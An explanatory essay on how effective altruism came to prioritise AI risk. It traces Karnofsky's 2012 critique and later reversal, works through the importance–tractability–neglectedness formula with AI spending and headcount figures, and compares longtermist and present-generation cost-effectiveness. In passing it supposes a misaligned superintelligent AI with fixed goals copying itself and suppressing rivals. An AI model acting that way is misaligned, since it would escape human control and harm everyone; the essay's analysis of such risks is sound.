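# Effective altruism and AI risk: how the movement chooses causes, careers and donations

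## What effective altruism is and how AI entered it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a research programme whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of time and money. It took shape around 2010, mostly as a way of choosing charities that help the world's poor. Its supporters now name three main causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, meaning disasters that could strike the whole world. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends the movement, called the third cause "the most controversial one" in an AFP explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026. This third cause includes AI, which many of the movement's leading organisations put first.

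### What the movement asks of people

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote the founding argument in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) starts from the mild-sounding principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a death.

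Almost everybody accepts that much, but Singer warns that the principle only looks uncontroversial. It applies regardless of distance or how many others could help, so a stranger in Bengal has the same claim on us as a neighbour's child ten yards away, and a bystander at the pond is not excused because other bystanders are doing nothing. Singer also rejects the argument that nobody need give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. Not everyone will give £5, so a larger gift will prevent suffering that a £5 gift would not. He concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to buy new clothes to look well dressed when the money could keep someone alive. On a stronger version of the principle, people should keep giving until another pound would hurt them as much as it helped others.

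The movement that grew out of this argument has officially dropped the demand for sacrifice. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then acting on the answer. William MacAskill is a philosopher who helped to found several of the organisations described below. His definition doesn't specify how much anyone must give, so a person who donates one per cent of her income can practise effective altruism if she looks hard for the best use of that money. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no mention of sacrifice in the definition. Ordinary members are closer to Singer's view. When a 2017 survey asked 1,843 of them whether they saw effective altruism as an obligation or an opportunity, 56.5 per cent chose duty or obligation and 37.7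 per cent chose opportunity. Anyone could fill in the survey, so MacAskill treats the figures as only suggestive.

Under this definition, everyone's wellbeing counts equally, as a working assumption, and any careful kind of evidence is allowed. MacAskill rejects the claim, made by some critics, that effective altruists trust only randomised trials. One of his counterexamples is the probability that humanity dies out in the next two centuries, which no trial could measure. AI could hardly have become one of the movement's causes if effective altruists accepted only evidence from trials.

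### The organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld worked in finance and wanted to give their money away well, but they found little good data on what charities achieved, so in 2007 they set up GiveWell to find it. Giving What We Can followed in November 2009, according to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, launched it with MacAskill and Bernadette Young. He had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so an academic who lived like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures in a lifetime.

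MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in February 2011 to give the same kind of advice about careers (since 2025 it has concentrated on AI). The two Oxford projects then needed a legal parent organization, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to name it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The founders had not meant the name for public use, but it caught on.

The large donations came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. GiveWell began a partnership with Good Ventures in 2011. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, began operating independently in 2017, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

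### How AI became a cause

The worry about AI is older than any of these organizations. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, a short essay about the many billions of happy lives that would be possible if humanity spread to the stars. Delay would prevent some of those lives, but extinction would prevent them all, so Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should above all reduce existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The broader view that effects on the far future should matter greatly, or most, in our decisions later became known as longtermism.

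Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would not share human values unless its makers took great care to give it those values, and that a machine without them could wipe out humanity. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on this problem.

Karnofsky met supporters of the Institute in 2007 and found their ideas fascinating, but he did not recommend it to donors. GiveWell's blog (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still did not think the Institute was a strong place to donate.

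Karnofsky (2012) gave his full reasons that May in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which first restates the Institute's case. In his summary, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 to 100 years, meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will try to maximise some numerical measure of how good the world is, and nobody will be able to stop it. Most such measures would be disastrous for us, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible. Somebody must therefore work out a theory of "Friendly" goals before the machine exists.

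Karnofsky thought the conclusion did not follow. He wrote that even if the Institute built its Friendly machine and a hundred of the world's best minds checked the proof of its safety, he would still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He reasoned that a single error in the proof, in the formal definition of safety or in the machine's model of the world would be enough, and that no one could run an experiment first.

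Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one without driving the car. A program that calculates which action would best serve a goal can either show the result to a person, which makes it a "tool", or carry out the action itself, which makes it an "agent". Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, like nearly all existing software, and he feared the Institute was making the danger worse by planning for agents. Finally, he objected that the scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought narrower programs might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

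The second half of the review is about the organisation. Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements, staff who believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational, and a theft of $118,803 in 2009 from a charity with a budget of $541,080. Supporters often told him that the stakes justified donating even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that a large enough benefit justifies acting on any probability, however small, and noted that the Institute's most prominent people rejected it too. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

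### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four years later Karnofsky made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy. He explained the reversal in a long personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the largest part of which concerns experts. In 2012 he had assumed that such an important topic must have qualified specialists, and that because they did not endorse the Institute, they presumably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

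Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made much the same case as the Institute, but more carefully. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning a machine's values with ours was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher make the point he had made about tools and agents. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 settled the matter for him, although he noted that the open letter that followed did not clearly endorse Bostrom's arguments.

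Part of the change was technical. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, was advancing fast, and he thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced programs whose workings people could barely inspect. Both developments undermined his idea of a tool that shows its reasoning to the user.

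Most of this removed a reason for doubt. It did less to show that the danger was real, because researchers who have never considered an argument have not tried and failed to refute it. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that in future he would give more weight to arguments that the relevant people in effective altruism took seriously. That is a defensible response to a real gap in expertise, but it also made a large foundation's judgement depend more on a small circle of people.

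The circle is visible in the posts that announced the new priority in May 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term transformative AI for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be wider than AGI, so that it would include a system that could only do science but did it well enough to transform the economy. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. (Estimates of when such AI will arrive are called timelines.) He thought the surveys of experts were too off-the-cuff to rely on. Much of his estimate came from long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they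 were not a representative sample.

Karnofsky made the case for acting in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished misuse, where a government or terrorist group uses a powerful system for its own ends, from accidents, where a capable system pursues a goal that its makers specified badly. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but given the stakes, he thought a modest probability was enough to give AI priority over the foundation's other causes for senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Before committing, the staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their network and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few well-known researchers they thought were likely sceptics declined to talk. Karnofsky's reservations included the risk of an "echo chamber" formed by his closest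 advisers and the effective altruism community.

Open Philanthropy later tried to put its beliefs in a form that outsiders could check. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the team doing this work from 2019 summarized the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted to present the argument so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff could follow it and either accept it or point to the mistake.

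The rest of the movement shifted more slowly. In the first survey of effective altruists, in 2014, 71 per cent supported work on global poverty and 54 per cent supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk, according to the EA Forum history. By 2019, 22 per cent said they had switched to the long-term future or existential risk from another cause since joining. Those causes received 34.3 per cent of the movement's funding in 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt that year.

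### Rationalists and AI safety researchers

Outsiders often confuse effective altruists with rationalists, and the two groups share many members. The rationalist community formed around the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and later *LessWrong*, where Yudkowsky was a leading author, and it focuses on how to think clearly. When Karnofsky first met people from that community in 2007, altruism did not seem to him to be one of their central concerns, and he believed that *LessWrong* rarely discussed charity before the middle of 2010. AI risk reached effective altruism largely through these people. Still, being a rationalist does not require giving to charity, and many effective altruists pay for malaria nets without any interest in *LessWrong*.

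AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, through technical means or policy. People in the field need not share a creed. Daniel Dewey, who then ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, divided the field's subject matter into two kinds of risk in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Misalignment risks concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks concern how powerful actors will respond to such systems.

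In 2016 most of the few organisations devoted to these risks had ties to effective altruism. Today many people who work on AI safety do not call themselves effective altruists, and some object to the label. Personal ties make it hard to say who belongs to the movement. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of it, but Karnofsky was once his roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, who co-founded the company with him.

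### From a cause to a result

Someone who wants to act on all this first compares whole problems and picks one, which effective altruists call cause prioritisation. If she picks AI, she looks for a job working on it, or for somebody she can usefully give money to. Then she has to ask what her work or gift changed, compared with what would have happened without it.

A donor can choose a promising cause and still fund the wrong organisation. In 2012 Karnofsky already thought existential risk a fairly promising cause, but he told donors who cared about it that knowing of no other organisation in the field was not a good enough reason to fund the Singularity Institute. They could instead put the money in a fund earmarked for the cause and wait for a better organisation. In 2016, when AI was among his own priorities, he wrote that the jury was still "very much out" on how much effective altruist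 organisations had accomplished.

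## How a cause is scored, and what the score says about AI

Effective altruists use the ITN framework to choose between problems as different as malaria and AI. They score each problem on its importance (how much good solving it would do), its tractability (how much progress extra effort would make) and its neglectedness (how few people are already working on it). The score is an estimate of what one more dollar or one more worker would achieve, so a terrible problem can score low if it already gets plenty of money.

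### Where the criteria came from

By 2013 GiveWell was looking for causes, as well as charities, that Good Ventures and other large donors might fund. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) explained why it would start with causes rather than charities. His staff kept finding that they couldn't judge a project until they knew who else funded similar work. They planned to spend about 20 hours on a first look at each cause and about three months on the best candidates. For each cause they would ask what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. They wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic funding relative to the importance and tractability of the problem.

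Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, written when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, gives fuller definitions. Importance is how many individuals an issue affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention others give it, particularly other major philanthropists. A cause is tractable if a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. The foundation looked for causes that were strong on some combination of these criteria, and it did not need numbers to do so.

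80,000 Hours worked out a quantitative version of the framework with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at Oxford, and published it as *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. This version calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". 80,000 Hours at first scored solvability by qualitative judgement. It later redefined solvability as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources going into it would solve, which made the three factors fit together as a formula.

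### The formula

A donor wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the formula splits it into three ratios that she multiplies together.

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | share of the problem solved ÷ proportional rise in resources |
| Neglectedness | proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollar |

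"Share of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "Proportional rise in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and the third, leaving good done divided by extra dollars.

In a hypothetical example, the world spends $10 million a year on a disease, and curing it completely would save a million years of healthy life. Each 1 per cent of the problem solved would then save 10,000 years. If a 1 per cent rise in spending, or $100,000, solves 0.05 per cent of the problem, it saves 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 years, at a cost of $200 per year of healthy life.

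Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, put the same thing in calculus in a 2016 talk. Write V for the good done, S for the share of the problem solved and R for the resources already going in. Then:

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (R × dS/dR) × (1/R)

He admitted that this is mathematically trivial, since he had only inserted terms that cancel. He did it because each piece is easier to interpret and measure than the whole. The middle term is an elasticity, which measures how much of a solution you get for a given proportional increase in work. The last term is one divided by the total amount of work. He preferred to call it "uncrowdedness" because people often use "neglected" to mean that an area deserves more money, which is what the formula is meant to determine.

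A very low value for any one factor can rule out a problem. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't spend an hour helping a bee, even though helping would be easy and nobody else is doing it, because so little is at stake. He also wouldn't work on perpetual motion machines, because they are impossible to build.

To make the numbers manageable, 80,000 Hours converts each factor to a logarithmic score, in which two extra points mean ten times as much. It then adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. Removing a 1 per cent risk of human extinction scores 14 for scale, the same as ending extreme poverty, and removing a 10 per cent risk scores 16. A problem that receives $1 billion a year scores 4 for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. A problem scores 4 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1 per cent of it.

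### Why the next dollar does less than the last

Neglectedness raises a cause's score only because returns diminish. People take the best opportunities first, which leaves harder ones for whoever comes later. The usual assumption about how fast returns diminish comes from a post by Cotton-Barratt, who proposed a "law of logarithmic returns". He argued that in a field with many separate problems, each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

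If each doubling of spending, R, solves the same share k of the problem, the share solved grows as k × log₂R. The next dollar solves k/(R ln 2) of the problem, where ln 2 is about 0.69, so doubling the spending halves the marginal value.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that these sums were all the money in the field and that each doubling solved 1 per cent of the problem. Another million dollars would solve about 0.0086 per cent of it at $168 million, but only about 0.0014 per cent at $1 billion, roughly a sixth as much. The extra $832 million would itself solve about 2.6 per cent of the problem, but a new donor's money would then achieve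 less because the cheapest opportunities would already be funded.

This holds only if nothing else changes, and the sixfold fall is based on one funder's totals, so it is not an estimate for the whole field. Estimates of importance and tractability have also changed over the same two years, but they would have to rise a lot to offset the fall. If only the estimated risk changed, it would have to rise from 5 to 30 per cent to do so.

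Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason to expect logarithmic returns. He considers a field with many problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, where the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. There are about as many problems that cost around $1 million to solve as problems that cost around $10 million. Solving the $10 million group costs ten times as much as solving the $1 million group and yields the same benefit, and the next group costs ten times as much again.

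Some evidence also supports the logarithmic curve. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is the pattern such a curve would produce. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States has followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that this may have other causes, and he calls his law a first approximation.

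### The figures for AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. Its August 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the problem. Its author went through a database of organisations and estimated what share of each one's staff worked directly on existential risks from AI. He left out people who were still training for the work, and even the time he spent on the profile, and he warned that the estimate involved a lot of subjective judgement.

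The current profile, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), dates from February 2026 and cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. Qureshi thinks this may be too low, since it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and her own organisation estimates a few thousand. The three figures use different definitions, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but the field has clearly grown several times over since 2022.

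The best figure for spending comes from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter by Benjamin Todd. He estimates that $1 billion a year goes to AI alignment and control, which is work to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them from taking over. His chart lists $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics, $100 billion for climate change and $1.7 trillion for welfare in the United States. He estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, and that only tens work directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power.

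Importance depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In the largest survey, from 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. Todd thinks 5 per cent is too low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in founding deep learning, has said 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. Dario Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which may cover more than extinction.

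Many qualified people think that estimate is far too high. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called the worry about extinction "preposterous", and Qureshi also lists Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell among the sceptics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and people with a strong record of accurate forecasts debated existential risks. Participants overall ranked AI as the most worrying risk, but the forecasters thought it was much smaller than the specialists did. Both the survey and the tournament are old by the standards of this subject. Qureshi expects the forecasters would now predict powerful AI sooner and would probably raise their estimates of the risk as a result.

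Timelines have shortened. On Metaculus, a website where hundreds of people forecast the arrival of AGI, the median estimate has fallen from 50 years away to five since 2020. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* is cautious about the date. It considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away.

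The formula has no separate term for timelines. They matter because a problem that becomes critical in five years leaves less time for others to start working on it, so today's effort is a larger share of all the effort it will ever receive. If AGI is 40 years away, many people will work on the risk before then, and a researcher who starts now is less scarce than the current headcount implies.

These inputs give a rough score. Removing a 5 per cent risk of extinction scores about 15.4 for scale, and annual spending of $1 billion scores 4 for neglectedness. If doubling the effort would solve 1 per cent of the problem, solvability adds 4, for a total of 23.4. The conversion table from 80,000 Hours translates this to one extra person lowering the risk by about one part in 20 million. The organisation calls such conversions extremely approximate and recommends using the scores only to compare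 problems.

### Which number puts AI at the top

Todd claims that work on AI is plausibly 100 times more valuable than work on the best global health programmes, because AI risks receive under 1 per cent as much investment and are existential in scale.

The first reason alone could account for the whole factor. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and about $1 billion on alignment and control. If returns are logarithmic, this difference favours AI by 300 to one, so an extra dollar would do more good in global health only if importance times tractability were more than 300 times as great there. Someone can therefore believe that AI is a much less promising problem overall and still give her next dollar to it. Cotton-Barratt would say that she gives AI a high marginal priority and a low absolute priority.

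That ratio somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because global health is a much broader category. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem will tend to beat a broad one, and that a motivated person could raise a problem's score by redefining it. A donor wouldn't give to the average health programme, and in the data Todd uses, the best treatments were about ten times as cost-effective as the mean. Adjusting for that lowers the ratio from 300 to 30, and a tenfold rise in spending on AI risk would then lower it to three. The best AI projects are presumably better than the average ones too, but nobody has comparable data on them.

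The problem of definition has become more pressing because "AI" is no longer a single entry. The September 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists loss of control and extreme power concentration as separate core problems, and catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment as emerging priorities. Separating them makes sense because they need different work, but it also makes each part look more neglected than the whole did.

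Spending explains much less about how the top problems rank against each other. Todd regards loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as nearly tied. If the ranking depended only on how few people work on each problem, concentration of power would be well ahead, with tens of people against 1,000. He must therefore think it is less important or harder to solve.

Tractability is the least certain input. Raising the risk estimate from 5 per cent to Amodei's 25 per cent multiplies the score by five, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent, as a sceptic might, divides the score by 50. The score changes by a factor of 100 depending on whether doubling the effort would solve 10 per cent of the problem or 0.1 per cent, and surveying researchers or counting staff cannot settle that question.

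### Where the formula can mislead

The logarithmic curve is the easiest assumption to replace. Cotton-Barratt says it should fit worst at the start and end of a field, and early returns may be higher than it predicts. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. It found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. AI safety is young, so the square root may suit it better, although counting good contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress.

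Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with a curve on which marginal value falls more slowly, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum. Marginal value on that curve is inversely proportional to R raised to the power 0.375, compared with a power of 1 for logarithmic returns and 0.5 for square-root returns. The choice of curve substantially changes the result of the earlier example.

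| Assumed returns | Fall in marginal value from $168 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 6 times |
| Square root | about 2.4 times |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 curve for GiveWell | about 2 times |

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, are broadly sympathetic to the movement but make a different complaint. They argue that its methods assume that benefits vary continuously with the scale of a charity's work, which is often false. A half-built bridge, for example, carries nobody. Likewise, if AI is safe only once researchers have completely solved some central problem, the entire benefit comes with the last dollar needed to solve it.

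A reader made a related point in a comment on the post where 80,000 Hours announced its new definition of solvability. Suppose a drug costs exactly $1 billion to develop. If the project has $10 million, doubling its funds covers 1 per cent of the cost. If it has $100 million, doubling covers 10 per cent. The drug looks more solvable as it becomes less neglected, and the two changes cancel exactly. Every dollar pays for a billionth of the drug whenever it is given, so a low budget is no reason to give in this case.

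Defenders answer that nobody knows where the threshold is. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) models this situation and concludes that expected benefits should often still grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Suppose that solving alignment will take somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion of work, and that each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. There are about ten doublings, so each has about a one in ten chance. The chance of success therefore rises smoothly with spending, even though the benefit would come in a single jump.

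I find no comparable rescue for tractability.

80,000 Hours concedes that tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it has to be forecast, while the others can be measured. For malaria, past campaigns show roughly what more money buys. Todd writes that for AI it is much harder to know whether you are making progress, and that people disagree radically about what needs doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book calling for a halt to the development of advanced AI, think alignment is close to impossible with current methods. Many people at AI companies expect to solve it in the ordinary course of their work. If either group is right, extra safety research achieves little, either because the problem is nearly impossible or because it will be solved anyway.

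80,000 Hours responds by scoring expected value, so that a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. It initially assumes that an intervention isn't very effective and raises the estimate only as far as the evidence allows. Todd adds that many concrete research projects now seem likely to help at least a little, and that if the problem proves insoluble, research will reveal this sooner and strengthen the case for a pause. These are sensible ways to handle ignorance, but the resulting score is still a judgement. The scale also can't represent work that makes the problem worse, because it is logarithmic and its lowest mark is for solving 0.01 per cent of the problem. In 2012, Karnofsky feared that the Singularity Institute's work would have this harmful effect.

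The formula also treats causes as if their benefits added up. *When causes multiply*, a post by a member of the movement, deals with cases where they don't. Safety research may be worth little if no company adopts it, and rules requiring safe methods may be worth little if nobody has invented any. Where two kinds of work multiply each other's value, a community should divide its money between them in proportion to their elasticities (the percentage by which the total benefit rises when spending on each rises by 1%), rather than give everything to the one with the higher score.

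### Is AI still neglected?

The 2022 profile described AI risk as a problem few people worked on, which was hard to dispute at the time. Since then, the largest funder has multiplied its budget, governments and companies have begun to treat advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe, and Todd writes that the risks "have become less neglected". He wonders whether a stranger problem is now where AI safety was in 2015, and suggests the moral status of digital minds, which only a handful of people work on.

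Qureshi still calls AI risks "severely neglected". She notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and that the World Health Organization has over 8,000. The comparison is loose because it counts all of those organizations' employees but only the people who focus on the most important AI risks. Todd compares the effort to reduce AI risks with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in making AI more powerful. That money doesn't belong in the neglectedness term, which covers only effort to solve the problem, but it makes the problem more urgent if it leads to dangerous systems arriving sooner.

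Much of the dispute is about which effort to count. AI companies train their models to follow instructions partly because customers want products that work, and some of that effort also reduces the risk of losing control of AI. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It leaves indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and adjusts for it under solvability, reasoning that doubling the deliberate effort will solve less if companies have already tried the obvious approaches. This is consistent, but it means that a large and growing amount of effort is reflected only in solvability, which people have to guess, though they can measure neglectedness. A reader who sees only the number of people working deliberately on AI risk will think the problem is more neglected than it is.

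The defenders have a better argument, based on why the problem is neglected. A shortage of effort is a good sign for a newcomer only if others are staying away for bad reasons, and Qureshi thinks they are. Companies are under pressure to move fast and don't bear the full cost of the risks they create, while politicians think about the next election. On this view, companies will spend on the safety problems that hurt sales, and the worst risks will stay underfunded even as total spending rises. This prediction is plausible, and a breakdown of the companies' safety budgets could help test it.

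Whether $1 billion a year is a little or a lot depends on how much the problem should get. Coefficient Giving says its global health and wellbeing portfolio aims to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money between causes until the last dollar does as much good in each. If returns are logarithmic, that happens when each cause's budget is proportional to its importance times its tractability. A cause is neglected if it gets less than that share, even if the sum is large. This is close to what Karnofsky meant in 2013 by funding that was low relative to importance and tractability. People who agree on every spending figure can therefore still disagree about whether a cause is neglected.

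AI may also have become less neglected for a donor than for someone choosing a job, if funding has risen sixfold while the number of capable workers has grown more slowly. In the formula, R can stand for either dollars or years of labour. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff time is the main thing keeping the foundation from achieving more.

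## Whether the priority for AI depends on future generations

The value of reducing extinction risk depends on whether future generations count. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. Longtermists think the second loss is far larger, and many effective altruists put AI ahead of malaria for that reason. Others think the danger to people already alive is enough to justify that priority.

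### The argument from the size of the future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. This assumes that the supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and nothing we do is likely to delay settlement by more than a few decades. By his calculation, a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

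In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make a more careful case that does not depend on space settlement. They claim that when people choose where to spend money or which career to follow, the best options are nearly always among the best for the far future, which they define as the time from about a century from now onward. They start by assuming that everyone's welfare counts equally, no matter when they live, and that an option is worth its expected value (the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then added up).

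They estimate how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, it has about 10,000 centuries left. At ten billion lives per century, that is 10¹⁴ lives, which they call their restricted estimate. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because even a small chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious machines raises the average enormously.

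A large future doesn't strengthen the case for prioritizing AI if the effects of our actions fade, as most do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world last. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligent AI with fixed goals could be another, because such a system could copy itself and suppress any rival. Changing the odds of entering such a state has effects for as long as the state lasts.

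For AI, they admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about what safety work achieves. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, so they take 0.1 per cent as a cautious minimum. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by at least one-hundredth, which is 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. They compare the result with malaria nets, which they credit with saving 0.025 lives per $100.

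| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Asteroid detection is the best-supported row, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and what it costs to look for them, but it does worse than nets on the restricted estimate. AI has the least evidence behind it, yet it is the only row that comes out ahead in every column. *Against longtermism*, a critic's blog post, quotes an earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that introduces the same 0.001 per cent with just the word "Suppose". The 2021 version splits the number into two judgements, which makes it easier to dispute, though it is still no better measured.

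The argument also requires that people in the distant future count fully, or nearly so. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount on later lives would defeat it. At 1 per cent a year, the entire future of a population of constant size counts for only as much as its next hundred years would without a discount. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Strong longtermism is simply correct* claims that the argument holds even if future people matter 0.001 per cent as much as present ones. That is true for 10²⁴ or 10¹⁸ future lives, but with 10¹⁴, AI safety would cost the equivalent of $100,000 per present life saved, and nets would be far more cost-effective.

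### Counting only people now alive

Suppose future generations don't count at all. If $1 billion cuts the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it saves an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, at $12,500 a life. If the effect is ten times larger, the same money saves an expected 800,000, at $1,250 a life.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 through vitamin A supplements and $5,500 through malaria nets, with its other two programmes in between. AI safety is therefore less cost-effective than all four programmes if the smaller effect is correct, and more cost-effective than all four if the larger one is. It matches malaria nets if $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.0023 percentage points, and vitamin A supplements if the reduction is 0.0036 points.

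Nobody has measured that effect. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose a very low risk, and if we replace their 0.1 per cent with the 5 per cent that the median AI researcher gave in surveys, the cost falls to $250 a life. This still assumes that $1 billion prevents one catastrophe in a hundred. If it prevents one in 10,000, the cost is $25,000 a life. This is the tractability term of the ITN formula, and it matters more if we don't count future generations. A longtermist can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still prefer AI, while someone who counts only the living should prefer vitamin A supplements if the true cost is more than 14 times the $250 estimate.

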